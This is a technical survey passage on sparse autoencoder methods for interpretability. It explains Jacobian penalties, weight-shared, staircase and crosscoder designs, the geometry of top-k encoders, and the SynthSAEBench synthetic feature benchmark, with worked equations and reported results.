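Shrinking every entry of the Jacobian would lower the penalty without removing any edges. Doubling every input latent and halving its decoder direction would leave the reconstruction unchanged, but a given change in the latent would have half the effect on the layer. Halving the output encoder's weights and doubling the output decoder's would also shrink the entries. Farnik and colleagues prevent both by resetting every decoder direction to length one after each training step.

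Training can still shrink the output encoder without any compensation from the decoder. This makes the output latents too weak and the reconstruction worse, which limits the shrinkage but does not prevent it. Suppose an output latent should have strength $s$, training scales it by a factor $c$, and its share of the penalty at full size is $p$. With squared errors added up, the relevant part of the loss is

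$$s^2 (1 - c)^2 + p\,c,$$

which is lowest at $c = 1 - p/(2s^2)$. In the aligned example with $\lambda = 1$, each output latent has $p = 0.25$, so the latent of 1.2 shrinks by about 9% and the latent of 3.0 by about 1%. Top-k removed the shrinkage that came from penalising latents, and the Jacobian penalty brings a little of it back. The effect should be smaller at $k = 32$, where each entry has much less weight.

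Shrinkage also makes sparsity harder to measure. Entries between active latents are almost never exactly zero, so Farnik and colleagues count how many exceed a threshold such as 0.01. That count would fall if every entry became smaller, even if the Jacobian were no sparser. They therefore compare $L_p$ norms of the Jacobian, where the $L_p$ norm is the $p$-th root of the sum of $|J_{ij}|^p$. Uniform shrinkage lowers all these norms by the same factor. If the Jacobian becomes sparser, the norms with low $p$ fall, while those with high $p$, which depend mostly on the largest entries, stay about the same. In a layer of Pythia-70M, they found slight shrinkage, but most of the change was an increase in sparsity.

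### Large changes to a latent

A derivative describes the effect of a very small change. An input latent could have a near-zero derivative even though switching it off completely would change the output a lot. A sparse Jacobian would then not mean a sparse set of connections.

Farnik and colleagues tested this by varying one active input latent while holding the others fixed, and recording one active output latent. In 88% of 10,000 sampled pairs, the relationship was a straight line, which means the derivative at one point gives the effect of a change of any size. Another 10% had the shape of a JumpReLU, with a jump at some threshold, and 2% fitted neither description. Straight lines were more common with Jacobian SAEs than with ordinary ones.

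In a second test on Pythia-410M, they lowered an input latent by 1, a large change given that the median active value was 2.5. The Jacobian entry predicted the size of the change in the output latent almost exactly for 97.7% of 10 million pairs. This percentage is high partly because most entries in a Jacobian SAE are close to zero, so many of the correct predictions are that the output latent will barely change. In most of the failures, the entry was near zero but the output latent changed a lot, typically because the intervention pushed the output latent past its jump and switched it off.

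Their tests also covered only output latents that were already active. The Jacobian has a zero for every output latent outside the top $k$, so it doesn't show when changing an input latent brings a new one in. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how often the set of active latents changes, using five public pairs of ordinary top-k SAEs at neighbouring layers of Pythia models, with a whole transformer block between the layers. Setting one active latent to zero changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases.

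These results are compatible because the 97.7% is a share of pairs, while Li counts interventions, each of which can affect many output latents. In Pythia-70M, 2.1% of the pairs that Farnik's team tested were in the cluster of switching failures. If such failures occurred independently, an intervention with 32 active output latents would switch off at least one of them about half the time, not counting any it switched on.

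Li also separated errors in the derivatives from errors caused by assuming that the same latents stay active. He measured error relative to the true change in the next layer's latents, so an error of 0 means a perfect prediction and an error of 1 is as bad as predicting no change.

| Prediction | Median error when one latent is set to zero |
|---|---|
| Derivatives, same latents stay active | 0.74 to 0.80 |
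| Derivatives, then a new top-k selection | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| Derivatives, same latents stay active, ReLU SAEs | 0.08 |

The derivatives predicted even large changes well, and most of the error came from the top-k selection. For a 10% reduction in a latent, the error was at most 0.02 with either method. ReLU SAEs had much less of this problem because a latent that switches on under ReLU starts from zero, whereas under top-k it jumps to about the value of the smallest active latent.

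Ignoring these switches may matter less for the model's behaviour. Li inserted the predicted latents into Pythia-70M and measured its preference for the correct verb form. The average error was 0.285 with a new top-k selection and 0.146 without one. The latents that switched on and off added up to a larger change than occurred in the model's real activations, and the SAE's reconstruction error cancelled the excess. Li tested only one task and one pair of ordinary SAEs, so it is unclear how far Jacobian SAEs share the problem. A sparse Jacobian is still weaker evidence for a sparse circuit than the 97.7% suggests, because it leaves out every effect of changing which latents are active.

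### Gated layers, LayerNorm and attention

The closed formula above applies to GPT-2-style feedforward layers. Most recent language models use gated layers, which multiply two sets of numbers together:

$$f(x) = W_2\big(\phi(W_g x) \odot W_u x\big),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Farnik and colleagues expect the extension to be fairly easy, and the product rule supports them. The derivative of a gated layer is

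$$W_2\Big[\mathrm{diag}\big(\phi'(W_g x) \odot W_u x\big)\,W_g + \mathrm{diag}\big(\phi(W_g x)\big)\,W_u\Big],$$

which has two terms of the same form as before. The linearity results are less certain to carry over. An input latent can now affect both factors of a product, so its effect can grow with the square of its strength.

A further difficulty arises when the SAEs are on the residual stream, since the skip connection and LayerNorm then come between them. Fillingham and colleagues derived a Jacobian for this arrangement by first replacing LayerNorm with DynamicTanh, a function that Zhu and colleagues proposed as a substitute:

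$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma \odot \tanh(\alpha \odot x) + \beta .$$

Training adjusts $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Each output entry depends on just one input entry, so the derivative is a diagonal matrix, which is cheap to store and multiply. The Jacobian between the active latents becomes

$$J^{\mathrm{active}} = W^{\mathrm{out}}_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big(I + W_2\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\phi'(h)\big)\,W_1\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\mathrm{DyT}'(\hat{x})\big)\Big)W^{\mathrm{in}}_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

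The identity matrix $I$ comes from the skip connection. Its contribution, $W^{\mathrm{out}}_{\mathrm{enc}} W^{\mathrm{in}}_{\mathrm{dec}}$, contains the dot products between output encoder rows and input decoder directions. The worked example had exactly this Jacobian. For features that the residual stream carries past the layer, the penalty is therefore lower when both SAEs use the same directions, which is also the aim of weight sharing. However, the scores Fillingham and colleagues tabulate for Jacobian SAEs are for the feedforward layer without the skip connection.

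The replacement has a cost, because the researchers must fine-tune the model and then study the altered version. They considered LayerNorm itself too expensive because its derivative is a full $d \times d$ matrix for every token. For GPT-2 Small, with 768 dimensions and texts of 1,024 tokens, they estimate 768 MB per text, although their own formula gives about 2.25 GB. But nobody needs to store that matrix. The product of LayerNorm's derivative and a vector $v$ is

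$$\frac{\gamma}{\sigma} \odot \Big(v - \mathrm{mean}(v) - n\,\mathrm{mean}(n \odot v)\Big),$$

where $n$ is the normalised input, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation before normalisation and $\gamma$ is LayerNorm's learned scale. This takes two averages for each of the $k$ active decoder directions. Memory alone is thus no reason to exclude LayerNorm, though the calculation would still add some time to every training step.

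Attention is harder because it mixes tokens, so a full Jacobian needs an entry for every pair of dimensions at every pair of positions. In GPT-2 Small that is $1{,}024^2 \times 768^2$, or about 600 billion entries, which Fillingham and colleagues put at 2.25 TB of memory, so they did not train Jacobian SAEs across whole transformer blocks.

Top-k would shrink this table too. With 32 active latents per token, a text of 1,024 tokens has 32,768 active latents on each side and about a billion pairs, roughly half of which are zero because tokens can't attend to later ones. At four bytes per entry, the table would take up about 4 GB, compared with 2.25 TB. It would still have about 1,000 times as many pairs as for a feedforward layer on the same text, and training would have to recompute it at every step.

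### Other ways to make the computation sparse

A transcoder is a wider feedforward layer that researchers train to imitate the original one, with only a few neurons active at a time. According to Farnik and colleagues, an active transcoder latent shows that the layer is doing something related to a concept, while the edges in a Jacobian SAE show which input latents an output latent depends on. They argue that the two methods' aims differ too much for a meaningful numerical comparison at present.

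*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) introduces a penalty closer to the Jacobian one. A crosscoder is an SAE that uses a single set of latents to reconstruct the activations of many layers. The paper starts with a bound on how far the model's activations can be from the crosscoder's reconstruction. The bound is easy to compute if each latent's effect on a layer is independent of the others, and the error grows when several latents contribute to the same neuron.

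Suppose three latents contribute 2.0, −0.5 and 0.3 to a neuron's input. With a ReLU and no bias, the neuron's output is 1.8. Applying the ReLU to each contribution separately and adding the results gives 2.3, so one cannot work out the neuron's output one latent at a time. If only the first latent contributed, the problem would disappear. The penalty is therefore the average size of all contributions except the largest:

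$$\lambda\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|z_j\,(W_1 d_j)_n\big|\,\Big], \qquad j \neq \text{the largest contributor},$$

where $z_j$ is the strength of latent $j$, $d_j$ is its decoder direction at the layer's input, and $n$ is the neuron. The average runs over latents, neurons, layers and inputs. In the example, it is the mean of 0.5 and 0.3.

The Jacobian penalty applies to the total effect of one latent on another, so contributions through different neurons can cancel. The crosscoder penalty applies at each neuron and does not depend on how many later latents that neuron affects. The crosscoder penalty also depends on how active the input latent is, whereas a Jacobian entry of 0.4 counts the same whether the input latent is at 0.1 or 10. The objection about small changes does not apply to the crosscoder penalty, because it uses actual contributions instead of derivatives.

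The main experiments used a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. In an ordinary crosscoder, the largest contributor made up, on average, 30% of the total contributions to a neuron. The penalty raised this to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 92% with a 25% increase.

In a further test, keeping only the largest contributor at each neuron in the model's middle layer retained 63% of the loss recovered by the full reconstruction with a moderate penalty, compared with 10% without one. A penalty five times as strong halved the quality of the full reconstruction in that layer. The latents remained about as easy to describe. When GPT-4o judged from written descriptions whether a latent would fire, it correctly identified 88% of active examples and 92% of inactive ones with a strong penalty, compared with 90% and 91% without one.

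The balance between concentration and reconstruction error was similar across Pythia models spanning three orders of magnitude in size, though the ablation and description tests mainly used the story model. Like the Jacobian penalty, this penalty covers only feedforward layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* partially treats attention and leaves LayerNorm to future work.

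## How weight-shared sparse autoencoders work

Weight-shared SAEs use the same encoder and decoder weights on both sides of a layer, so their dictionaries are aligned by construction, whereas a Jacobian SAE pair relies on a penalty to align them. Researchers use "shared", "tied" and similar terms for several designs, not all of which affect connections between layers.

### Tying the encoder to the decoder

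In most SAEs each latent has an encoder row and a separate decoder direction. Cunningham and colleagues use a single direction for both, so the decoder matrix is the transpose of the encoder matrix:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\top} z .$$

The encoder and decoder share weights because the direction that detects a feature is expected to be much the same as the one that defines it. Sharing weights also halves the memory the SAE needs and leaves no doubt about which direction to interpret. In tests, it did not hurt performance on the residual stream but did hurt it somewhat on feedforward layers.

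Tying makes the encoder less accurate when features overlap. Suppose two features have directions $p = (1, 0)$ and $r = (0.6, 0.8)$. When only $r$ is present, at strength 1, an encoder row equal to $p$ gives a false reading of 0.6. A bias of −0.6 would remove it, but would also reduce the reading for $p$ at strength 1 to 0.4. A separate encoder row could be $(1, -0.75)$, which gives exactly 1 for $p$ and 0 for $r$. Most overlaps in a real model should be much smaller than 0.6.

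A milder version ties the two matrices only at the start of training. Gao and colleagues did this to reduce dead latents, and Anthropic's interpretability team did the same for the top-k and gated SAEs in its June 2024 comparison. The matrices can differ from the first training step onward, so the finished SAE has as many independent weights as an untied one. Neither form of tying shares weights between SAEs for different layers.

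### One dictionary for every layer

Directions in the residual stream tend to persist from layer to layer, so one dictionary might serve every layer. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* on BERT, an early language model with 12 layers. They used an iterative algorithm instead of an encoder to search for the best sparse combination of dictionary directions for each activation vector.

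With a single dictionary, researchers can follow the same direction through the network. For example, one direction responded to the word "left". At the input it was active for every sense of the word, but by layer 4 its strongest activations were all for the verb, as in "he left the building". A simple classifier using only this direction's activation at layer 4 identified the verb with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 96.5%, about the same as a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech. This is a single hand-picked word, so it illustrates the method more than it tests it.

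*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) used a top-k SAE instead. Its multi-layer SAE has one encoder and one decoder for all layers, and it treats the activation vector at each layer as a separate training example. A text of 1,000 tokens in a six-layer model gives 6,000 examples, each with its own $k$ active latents. Activation norms grow from layer to layer, so a plain squared error would give the later layers more weight. Lawson and colleagues avoid this by standardising the activations and dividing the error by the variance.

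In three Pythia models, the multi-layer SAE reconstructed activations about as well as separate SAEs for each layer. Training it on a given text took about as much computation as training all the separate SAEs, so its advantage is that all layers share one set of latents.

Lawson and colleagues found that most latents were active at several layers over 10 million tokens, but at only one layer on any single token. They had expected a latent to switch on at some layer and then stay on. They measured the spread across layers as the variance of the layer number at which a latent was active, weighting each layer by the latent's strength there. Over all tokens, the variance for one latent was on average 54% to 88% of the variance for all latents pooled, so most latents were not specific to a layer. Within one token, it was only about 1% to 10% of the latent's overall variance. A latent might therefore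 fire at layer 3 on one token and at layer 5 on another, without persisting from 3 to 5 on either.

They attribute this to representations drifting as later layers modify them. They tried to correct for this with the tuned lens, a set of linear maps that translate each layer's activations into the final layer's coordinates, but the results stayed much the same. The top-k rule may also contribute. A latent that ranks 30th out of 32 at one layer drops out at the next if three others overtake it, even if its direction is still present at the same strength.

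### Crosscoders

A crosscoder also covers many layers with one set of latents, but it shares the latents' strengths instead of their weights. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the design in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. In the general form that *fmxcoders* (2026) describes, it computes

$$z = S\Big(\sum_{\ell} W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{enc}}\, x_{\ell} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_{\ell} = W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b^{\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

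where $x_\ell$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$ and $S$ is a sparsity rule such as top-k. Training lowers the reconstruction error across all the layers. Each latent has one strength per token but a different encoder row and decoder direction at every layer, so a single latent can represent a feature whose direction drifts. A multi-layer SAE might need several latents for the same feature.

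In this basic form, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls acausal, a latent can depend on later layers than the one it helps to reconstruct. Causal crosscoders read only from the current layer and earlier ones. According to the survey, crosscoders remove the duplicate latents that complicate circuits. A feature that persists through five layers is represented by one latent, so the circuit needs no edges between copies.

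The drawback is that each latent has a single strength for all layers. Lawson and colleagues started with this kind of design but dropped it because it can't show how a latent's activity changes from layer to layer. They also doubted that one code suits both early layers, which mostly represent the current token, and late layers, which represent more of the context. Fillingham and colleagues chose SAEs because they give each edge a clear meaning. An SAE describes the activations at one point in the model, so any effect of its latents on those of a later SAE must pass through the layers in between.

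### Dictionaries shared between models

Crosscoders can also compare two models, and some versions used for this share weights. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), a chosen subset of latents has the same decoder directions in both models. These shared latents have a sparsity penalty 10% to 20% as large as the others', which encourages them to represent what the models have in common. The remaining latents can then specialise in the differences.

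*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) uses one set of latents for four language models of about a billion parameters each. Despite the name, each model has its own encoder and decoder weights. The models share the list of latents, so latent 500 should mean the same thing in all four and researchers need to describe it only once.

Training first splits the text into spans that align across the four models' different tokenizations. It then encodes each model's activations, scales the four latent vectors to equal length, adds them together and applies top-k to the sum. All four models use the selected latents, each with its own activation strengths. Each decoder learns to reconstruct its own model's activations, both from that model's latents and from the other models' latents. Half the time, the selection uses only one model's latents instead of the sum, so that the finished SAE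 can also work with a single model.

With one model at a time, the shared latents explained an average of 80.3% of the variance in activations, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs, or 96.6% as much. A crosscoder explained 57.4%. The latents' roles matched less closely between models than their descriptions did. Scores for how a latent relates to a model's input and to its output correlated between models at only 0.52 and 0.48, respectively. Ognev and colleagues took activations from one depth in each model, about 85% of the way through, so their results are not direct evidence about connections between layers.

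### The staircase design

The staircase SAE of Fillingham and colleagues lies between separate SAEs for each layer and a single dictionary for all layers. SAEs are attached at several points in the residual stream. A four-layer transformer has five of these points, one before the first layer and one after each layer. The SAE at each point can use the latents from all earlier points, plus a block of new ones.

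There is one large encoder matrix and one large decoder matrix. If each block has $n$ latents, position $i$ uses the first $ni$ rows of the encoder and the first $ni$ columns of the decoder:

$$z^{i} = \mathrm{TopK}\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}[1{:}ni]\,(x^{i} - b^{i}_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b^{i}_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{i} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}[1{:}ni]\,z^{i} + b^{i}_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

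With blocks of 512, position 1 has latents 1 to 512, position 2 has latents 1 to 1,024, and position 5 has all 2,560. These slices are nested, so latent 7 has the same encoder row and decoder direction at every position.

The reconstruction error at each position trains every latent available there. The first block therefore learns from activations at all five positions, while the fifth block learns only from those at the fifth. Fillingham and colleagues give the loss as a plain squared error, without the correction for scale that Lawson and colleagues use. If activations also grow from layer to layer in Fillingham and colleagues' model, the later positions have the most influence over the weights that all five positions share.

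Unlike the weights, the biases are separate for each position. The decoder bias $b^{i}_{\mathrm{dec}}$ lets each SAE centre the activations at its own position. The encoder bias $b^{i}_{\mathrm{enc}}$ lets each SAE switch off an old latent that doesn't help at its position. Suppose latent 7 is useful at position 1, but at position 4 its encoder row gives 2.0 on tokens where the latent only adds error. A bias of −10 at position 4 lowers the pre-activation to −8, which the ReLU sets to zero. The latent still works at position 1 because its bias there is different, whereas switching it off with a shared bias would switch it off at every position.

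Gradient descent learns these biases. While an active latent increases the reconstruction error at a position, each training step lowers its bias there, until the latent drops out of the top $k$ and stops receiving a gradient at that position. In practice, the bias therefore only needs to be low enough to keep the latent out of the top $k$, though updates to the shared encoder row from other positions could make the latent active again.

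If every position switched off all its old latents, the result would be five ordinary SAEs with 512 latents each, so a staircase SAE can represent anything those five can.

### Counting the parameters

The SCALAR paper's very small transformer has a residual stream of width 64. One SAE with 512 latents therefore has $512 \times 64$ encoder weights and as many decoder weights, or 65,536 in total, so five separate SAEs have 327,680. The staircase has the same total, with one encoder matrix of $2{,}560 \times 64$ and one decoder matrix of the same size.

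The staircase and five separate SAEs differ in parameter count only because of their biases. The five SAEs have 2,560 encoder biases, while the staircase has $512 \times (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 7{,}680$, because each position needs an encoder bias for every latent it can use. Both have 320 decoder biases. The staircase's 5,120 extra biases equal about 1.6% of the number of weights, close to the 1.5% that Fillingham and colleagues report.

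A crosscoder with 512 latents over the same five positions would also have 327,680 weights. Each of its latents would have five encoder rows and five decoder directions, whereas the staircase has five times as many latents, each with one encoder row and one decoder direction.

The staircase has the same number of parameters as the separate SAEs, but it computes three times as many pre-activations per token, 7,680 across the five positions. The difference in possible edges is even larger. Between positions 4 and 5, the staircase has $2{,}048 \times 2{,}560$, or about 5.2 million, which is twenty times the 262,144 between two separate SAEs of 512 latents each. Because of this difference, Fillingham and colleagues give SCALAR scores both as measured and divided by the number of possible edges.

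### Why reuse should remove edges

Suppose the residual stream contains two features, with perpendicular directions $p$ and $q$, and a layer leaves both unchanged. The SAE before the layer has one latent for each feature. A separately trained SAE after the layer might have one latent for $p$ and one for the diagonal $(p + q)/\sqrt{2}$, as happens with absorption. The $p$ latent before the layer then affects both latents after it, and the $q$ latent affects the diagonal one, which makes three edges even though the layer has computed nothing. If the second SAE reuses the latents for $p$ and $q$, there are only two edges, each connecting a latent to itself.

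The skip connection's part of the Jacobian leads to the same conclusion. It consists of the dot products between the later SAE's encoder rows and the earlier SAE's decoder directions. With separate SAEs, nothing in the reconstruction loss keeps these products small. For reused latents in a staircase SAE, the rows and directions come from a single dictionary. A good SAE that encodes its own reconstruction should get back nearly the same latents. Ignoring biases, this requires each latent's encoder row to have a dot product near 1 with its own decoder direction and mostly near 0 with those of other latents active at the same time. A reused latent should therefore have one strong edge, to itself, and weak edges to the rest.

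This argument covers only information that passes through unchanged, so it gives no reason to expect fewer edges for what the attention and feedforward layers compute. The design also does not force reuse, because the loss contains only reconstruction errors. A new block can therefore learn a direction that an old block already has. If both copies were active, $p$ would again have two edges instead of one.

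### How much the layers reuse

Fillingham and colleagues counted the active latents from each block. At any layer, about 55% to 75% came from earlier layers' blocks and 25% to 45% were new. They describe this as compatible with an earlier study in which Balcells and colleagues looked at features that pass through several layers in ordinary SAEs.

As a baseline for these percentages, if every available latent were equally likely to be active, old latents would make up 50% of active latents at position 2 and 80% at position 5, matching their share of the dictionary. The observed range falls between these two figures. At position 5, new latents are a fifth of the dictionary but at least a quarter of the active latents, which fits Fillingham and colleagues' remark that each layer tends to favour its own block. The staircase does reuse old latents, but their overall share shows no preference for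 them.

The count also doesn't show whether a latent was active at both positions on the same token. An old latent that is active at position 4 counts as reused even if it was inactive at position 1 on that token. This was the usual pattern in the multi-layer SAEs of Lawson and colleagues. The staircase may behave differently, since it has separate biases and restricts which latents early positions can use, but the pass-through feature explanation depends on latents staying active from one position to the next on the same token.

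Fillingham and colleagues also trained a variant with detached gradients. Each position could use old latents, but its reconstruction error could change only the weights of its own new block, so the first block learned only from activations at position 1. With $k = 10$, later positions hardly used old latents, and the variant did worse than ordinary SAEs.

This result counts against the simplest version of the pass-through idea, in which features keep exactly the same directions from layer to layer. If they did, latents trained at position 1 should have been useful at position 2 without further training. Drift could explain why they weren't, but so could top-k's tendency to favour latents that get into the top k early, since the new block adapts to its own position from the start. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It does show that reuse in the normal staircase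 depends on training old latents on later activations, so the 55% to 75% figure partly reflects directions that training has adjusted to suit several layers at once.

### Reconstruction at equal size

Fillingham and colleagues compared how much several SAE designs, all with $k = 10$, raised the model's loss. With a width of 64 and five positions, their sizes work out as follows:

| SAE | Latents available at positions 1 to 5 | Weights |
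|---|---|---|
| Separate top-k SAEs | 512 at each | 327,680 |
| Staircase | 512, rising to 2,560 | 327,680 |
| Top-k, same matrices at every position | 2,560 at each | 327,680 |
| Staircase with separate matrices at each position | 512, rising to 2,560 | 983,040 |
| Separate, larger top-k SAEs | 2,560 at each | 1,638,400 |

Among the designs with 327,680 weights, the staircase raised the loss least. Part of its advantage over separate SAEs probably comes from having more latents to choose from. At position 5, it picks its ten latents from 2,560, while the separate SAE picks from 512.

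The design that uses the same matrices at every position is a better control, because it has at least as many latents as the staircase at each one. If it also has separate biases for each position, it could reproduce the staircase exactly by switching off the later blocks at early positions. The staircase's lead over it would then have to come from easier training, perhaps because some latents don't have to work for every layer.

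The two designs with more weights tended to reconstruct better than the rest. One of them has the same number of latents as the staircase at each position and differs only in not sharing them. Sharing thus saves parameters but makes reconstruction somewhat less accurate for a dictionary of a given size. The SCALAR comparison includes neither of these larger designs. Its baseline is separate SAEs with 512 latents, so the staircase's scores there combine the effects of sharing weights and having a larger dictionary.

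## Evidence from theory and from artificial data with known features

Jacobian and staircase SAEs both use top-k encoders, so they share whatever limits the top-k rule puts on what a latent can detect. Researchers have studied those limits in theory and on artificial data with known features.

### What each encoder can separate

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, start from the encoder's last step, which turns the pre-activations $v$ into latents. For several sparsity rules, this step is a projection, meaning that it replaces $v$ with the nearest point in a fixed set $S$:

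$$\Pi_S(v) = \underset{\pi \in S}{\arg\min}\; \lVert \pi - v \rVert_2^2 .$$

For ReLU, $S$ contains every vector without negative entries. The vector in $S$ nearest to the earlier pre-activations, $(3.0, 1.2, 0.9, -0.4)$, is $(3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0)$. For top-k, vectors in $S$ must also have at most $k$ non-zero entries, so with $k = 2$ the nearest is $(3.0, 1.2, 0, 0)$. JumpReLU is the sum of a ReLU and a step function, both shifted to the threshold.

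The choice of $S$ determines the region of activation space where a latent can be active. Hindupur and colleagues argue that a latent can represent a single concept, their word for a feature, only if this region matches the region where the concept occurs.

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active wherever $w_i \cdot x + b_i$ exceeds a fixed value. That region is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary, so these encoders work only for concepts that a flat boundary can separate from all the others.

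Top-k latents compete with each other. Latent $i$ ranks above latent $j$ when

$$(w_i - w_j) \cdot x > 0 ,$$

and the boundary of each such comparison passes through the origin. Together, the comparisons give each latent a region made of pyramids with their tips at the origin. Doubling $x$ doubles every pre-activation and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the selection depends only on the direction of $x$. Top-k can thus separate concepts that lie in different directions, even when no flat boundary could, but it can't separate concepts that share a direction and differ only in strength. It also gives every input the same number of latents, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

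The regions are pyramids only if the encoder has no bias. Fillingham and colleagues include a bias, so their comparisons have the form $w_i \cdot x + b_i > w_j \cdot x + b_j$, and strength can affect the ranking. BatchTopK uses a fixed threshold after training, so its latents' regions are half-spaces, as in JumpReLU. The Jacobian penalty and weight sharing affect which encoder rows training produces, but not the kinds of region a top-k latent can have.

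### Tests on clusters, a grammar and images

Hindupur and colleagues first tested the half-space limit on six clusters of points in a plane. The clusters were 60 degrees apart, and their distances from the origin alternated between 1 and 3. Each inner cluster lies inside the triangle formed by the three outer ones, so no straight line can separate it from all the others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 score of 1 for an outer cluster but at most 0.5 for an inner one.

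The geometry explains that figure. A half-space facing an inner cluster also contains its two outer neighbours. A latent that fires throughout this half-space catches every point of the inner cluster, but only a third of its activations are correct, which gives an F1 of 0.5. A tilted half-space could include just one neighbour and reach about 0.67, so training did not quite reach the best possible F1.

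The six clusters all lie in different directions, so top-k should have separated them. It scored about the same on inner and outer clusters, and somewhat poorly on both. It also had the lowest reconstruction error of the designs, because it used two latents as coordinate axes for the whole plane. However, the smallest $k$ was 4, more than the number of dimensions in the data, so the top-k rule did little to make latents specialise. The result is therefore weak evidence about top-k at the sparsity levels people use.

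The results of the dimension test fit the theory better. Some concepts seem to need several dimensions. For example, language models represent the days of the week as a circle, which takes two. Hindupur and colleagues generated five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions and equal total variance. Top-k explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the larger clusters and reached 80% on nearly all of them at most settings.

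They then tested two trained networks. The first was a two-layer transformer trained on sentences from an artificial grammar with English word order, with parts of speech as the concepts. Top-k needed a different $k$ for each part of speech to bring the error below 5% of the variance, and ReLU and JumpReLU scored highest at a different sparsity for each. The second was DINOv2, a large image network, which they ran on photographs from ten classes. With ReLU, JumpReLU and top-k, latents for different classes often fired on the same inputs.

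All these tests also included a new encoder, SpaDE, designed to avoid both limits. It measures the squared distance from the activation vector to each of a set of learned points, then projects the result onto the set of non-negative vectors whose entries add up to 1. The number of non-zero entries can vary, and each latent's region can be a small area around its point. SpaDE's best latents had an F1 of 1 for both kinds of cluster in the plane, for the parts of speech and for four of the ten image classes.

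The concepts in these tests exclude one another, since each point belongs to one cluster and each word to one part of speech. Superposition, however, involves features that are present together and whose directions add up. Distance to a learned point is a natural way to detect a cluster, but it may work less well when dozens of features contribute to the same vector. Hindupur and colleagues did not test SpaDE on a model of natural language.

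In the experiments on two-dimensional data, ReLU latents activated for the inner clusters but also for neighbouring ones. This supports the claim that a mismatch between encoder and data makes latents less specific. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, a summary for a wider audience by Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), goes further than the experiments in claiming that if a concept lies outside the bounds set by the encoder, the latent "will never activate for it".

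### From a few features to thousands

Artificial data for studying superposition must combine many features in one vector. Elhage and colleagues did this in 2022 with toy models that had five features in two dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) write in *SynthSAEBench* that toy experiments of this kind have fewer than ten independent features, which are too few and too simple for comparing SAE designs.

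Artificial data with independent features leaves out much of what makes the task hard. In real text, some features occur together, some are special cases of others, and some are thousands of times more common than others. An SAE also probably has fewer latents than the model has features. Even one of these complications can change the result, as Chanin and colleagues showed when they found absorption in a four-feature experiment.

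SynthSAEBench includes all these complications at a larger scale. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 Small. Each artificial activation vector is

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, d_i + b ,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is its strength on this sample and $b$ is a fixed offset. The program generates a sample as follows:

1. It draws a normally distributed number $g_i$ for each feature, with correlations between the numbers.
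2. Feature $i$ fires if $g_i$ exceeds a threshold that matches its target frequency. For a feature that should fire on 1% of samples, the threshold is 2.33.
3. Each feature that fires gets a random strength, on average between 4 and 5.
4. Features in a hierarchy switch off if their parent is off. If several children of one parent fire, the program keeps one at random.
5. The strength of each remaining child is scaled up or down with its parent's strength.
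6. The program adds up the directions, weighted by strength.

The hierarchy models cases such as "golden retriever", which implies "dog", which in turn implies "animal". It consists of 128 trees, each with one root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. The trees contain 10,880 features, and the other 5,504 stand alone. Because a child can fire only when its parent does, the program raises the child's initial probability to compensate. For example, a child that should fire on 2% of samples, with a parent that fires on 10%, starts with a probability of 20%. A similar correction allows for competition between siblings.

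Target frequencies range from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest, and fall roughly with the square root of a feature's rank. On average, 34 features are active at once. Correlations outside the hierarchy are weak. With the standard settings, the correlation between two features' underlying numbers is typically about 0.05, positive or negative.

The feature directions are random, then briefly optimised to make them more nearly perpendicular. Superposition is the overlap that remains. On average, a feature's largest overlap with any other, measured as a cosine, is about 0.15. For random directions, this is roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln N / D}$ for $N$ features in $D$ dimensions, so it depends much more on the width of the network than on the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the formula without the 2, which would make the overlap 0.11. They estimate that a billion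 features in Gemma-2-2B would overlap about as much as these do.

### Which designs find the true features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs of five designs, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million samples. They varied L0 from 15 to 45 and repeated each run with five random seeds. The designs included the L1 SAE, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, but not a plain top-k SAE.

The fourth was a Matryoshka SAE, which divides its latents into nested groups. It is trained to reconstruct the activations from the first 128 latents alone, from the first 512, from the first 2,048 and from all 4,096. This encourages the SAE to put common, general features in the early latents. A staircase SAE also has nested groups, but each group reconstructs activations at a different layer, so a good result for Matryoshka SAEs doesn't directly apply to staircase SAEs.

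The fifth, a matching pursuit SAE, selects latents one at a time. It picks the latent whose direction best fits the vector, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. This makes the encoder more flexible than a single matrix multiplication.

The SAEs were scored in two ways that require knowing the true features. One score pairs each latent with a different feature and averages the cosines between their directions. The other is the F1 score of each latent as a detector of the feature it matches best. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both, with a top F1 of about 0.88, even though their reconstructions were poor. Matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstructions but did poorly on both measures. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs fell in between and were almost identical at an L0 of 20 or 25.

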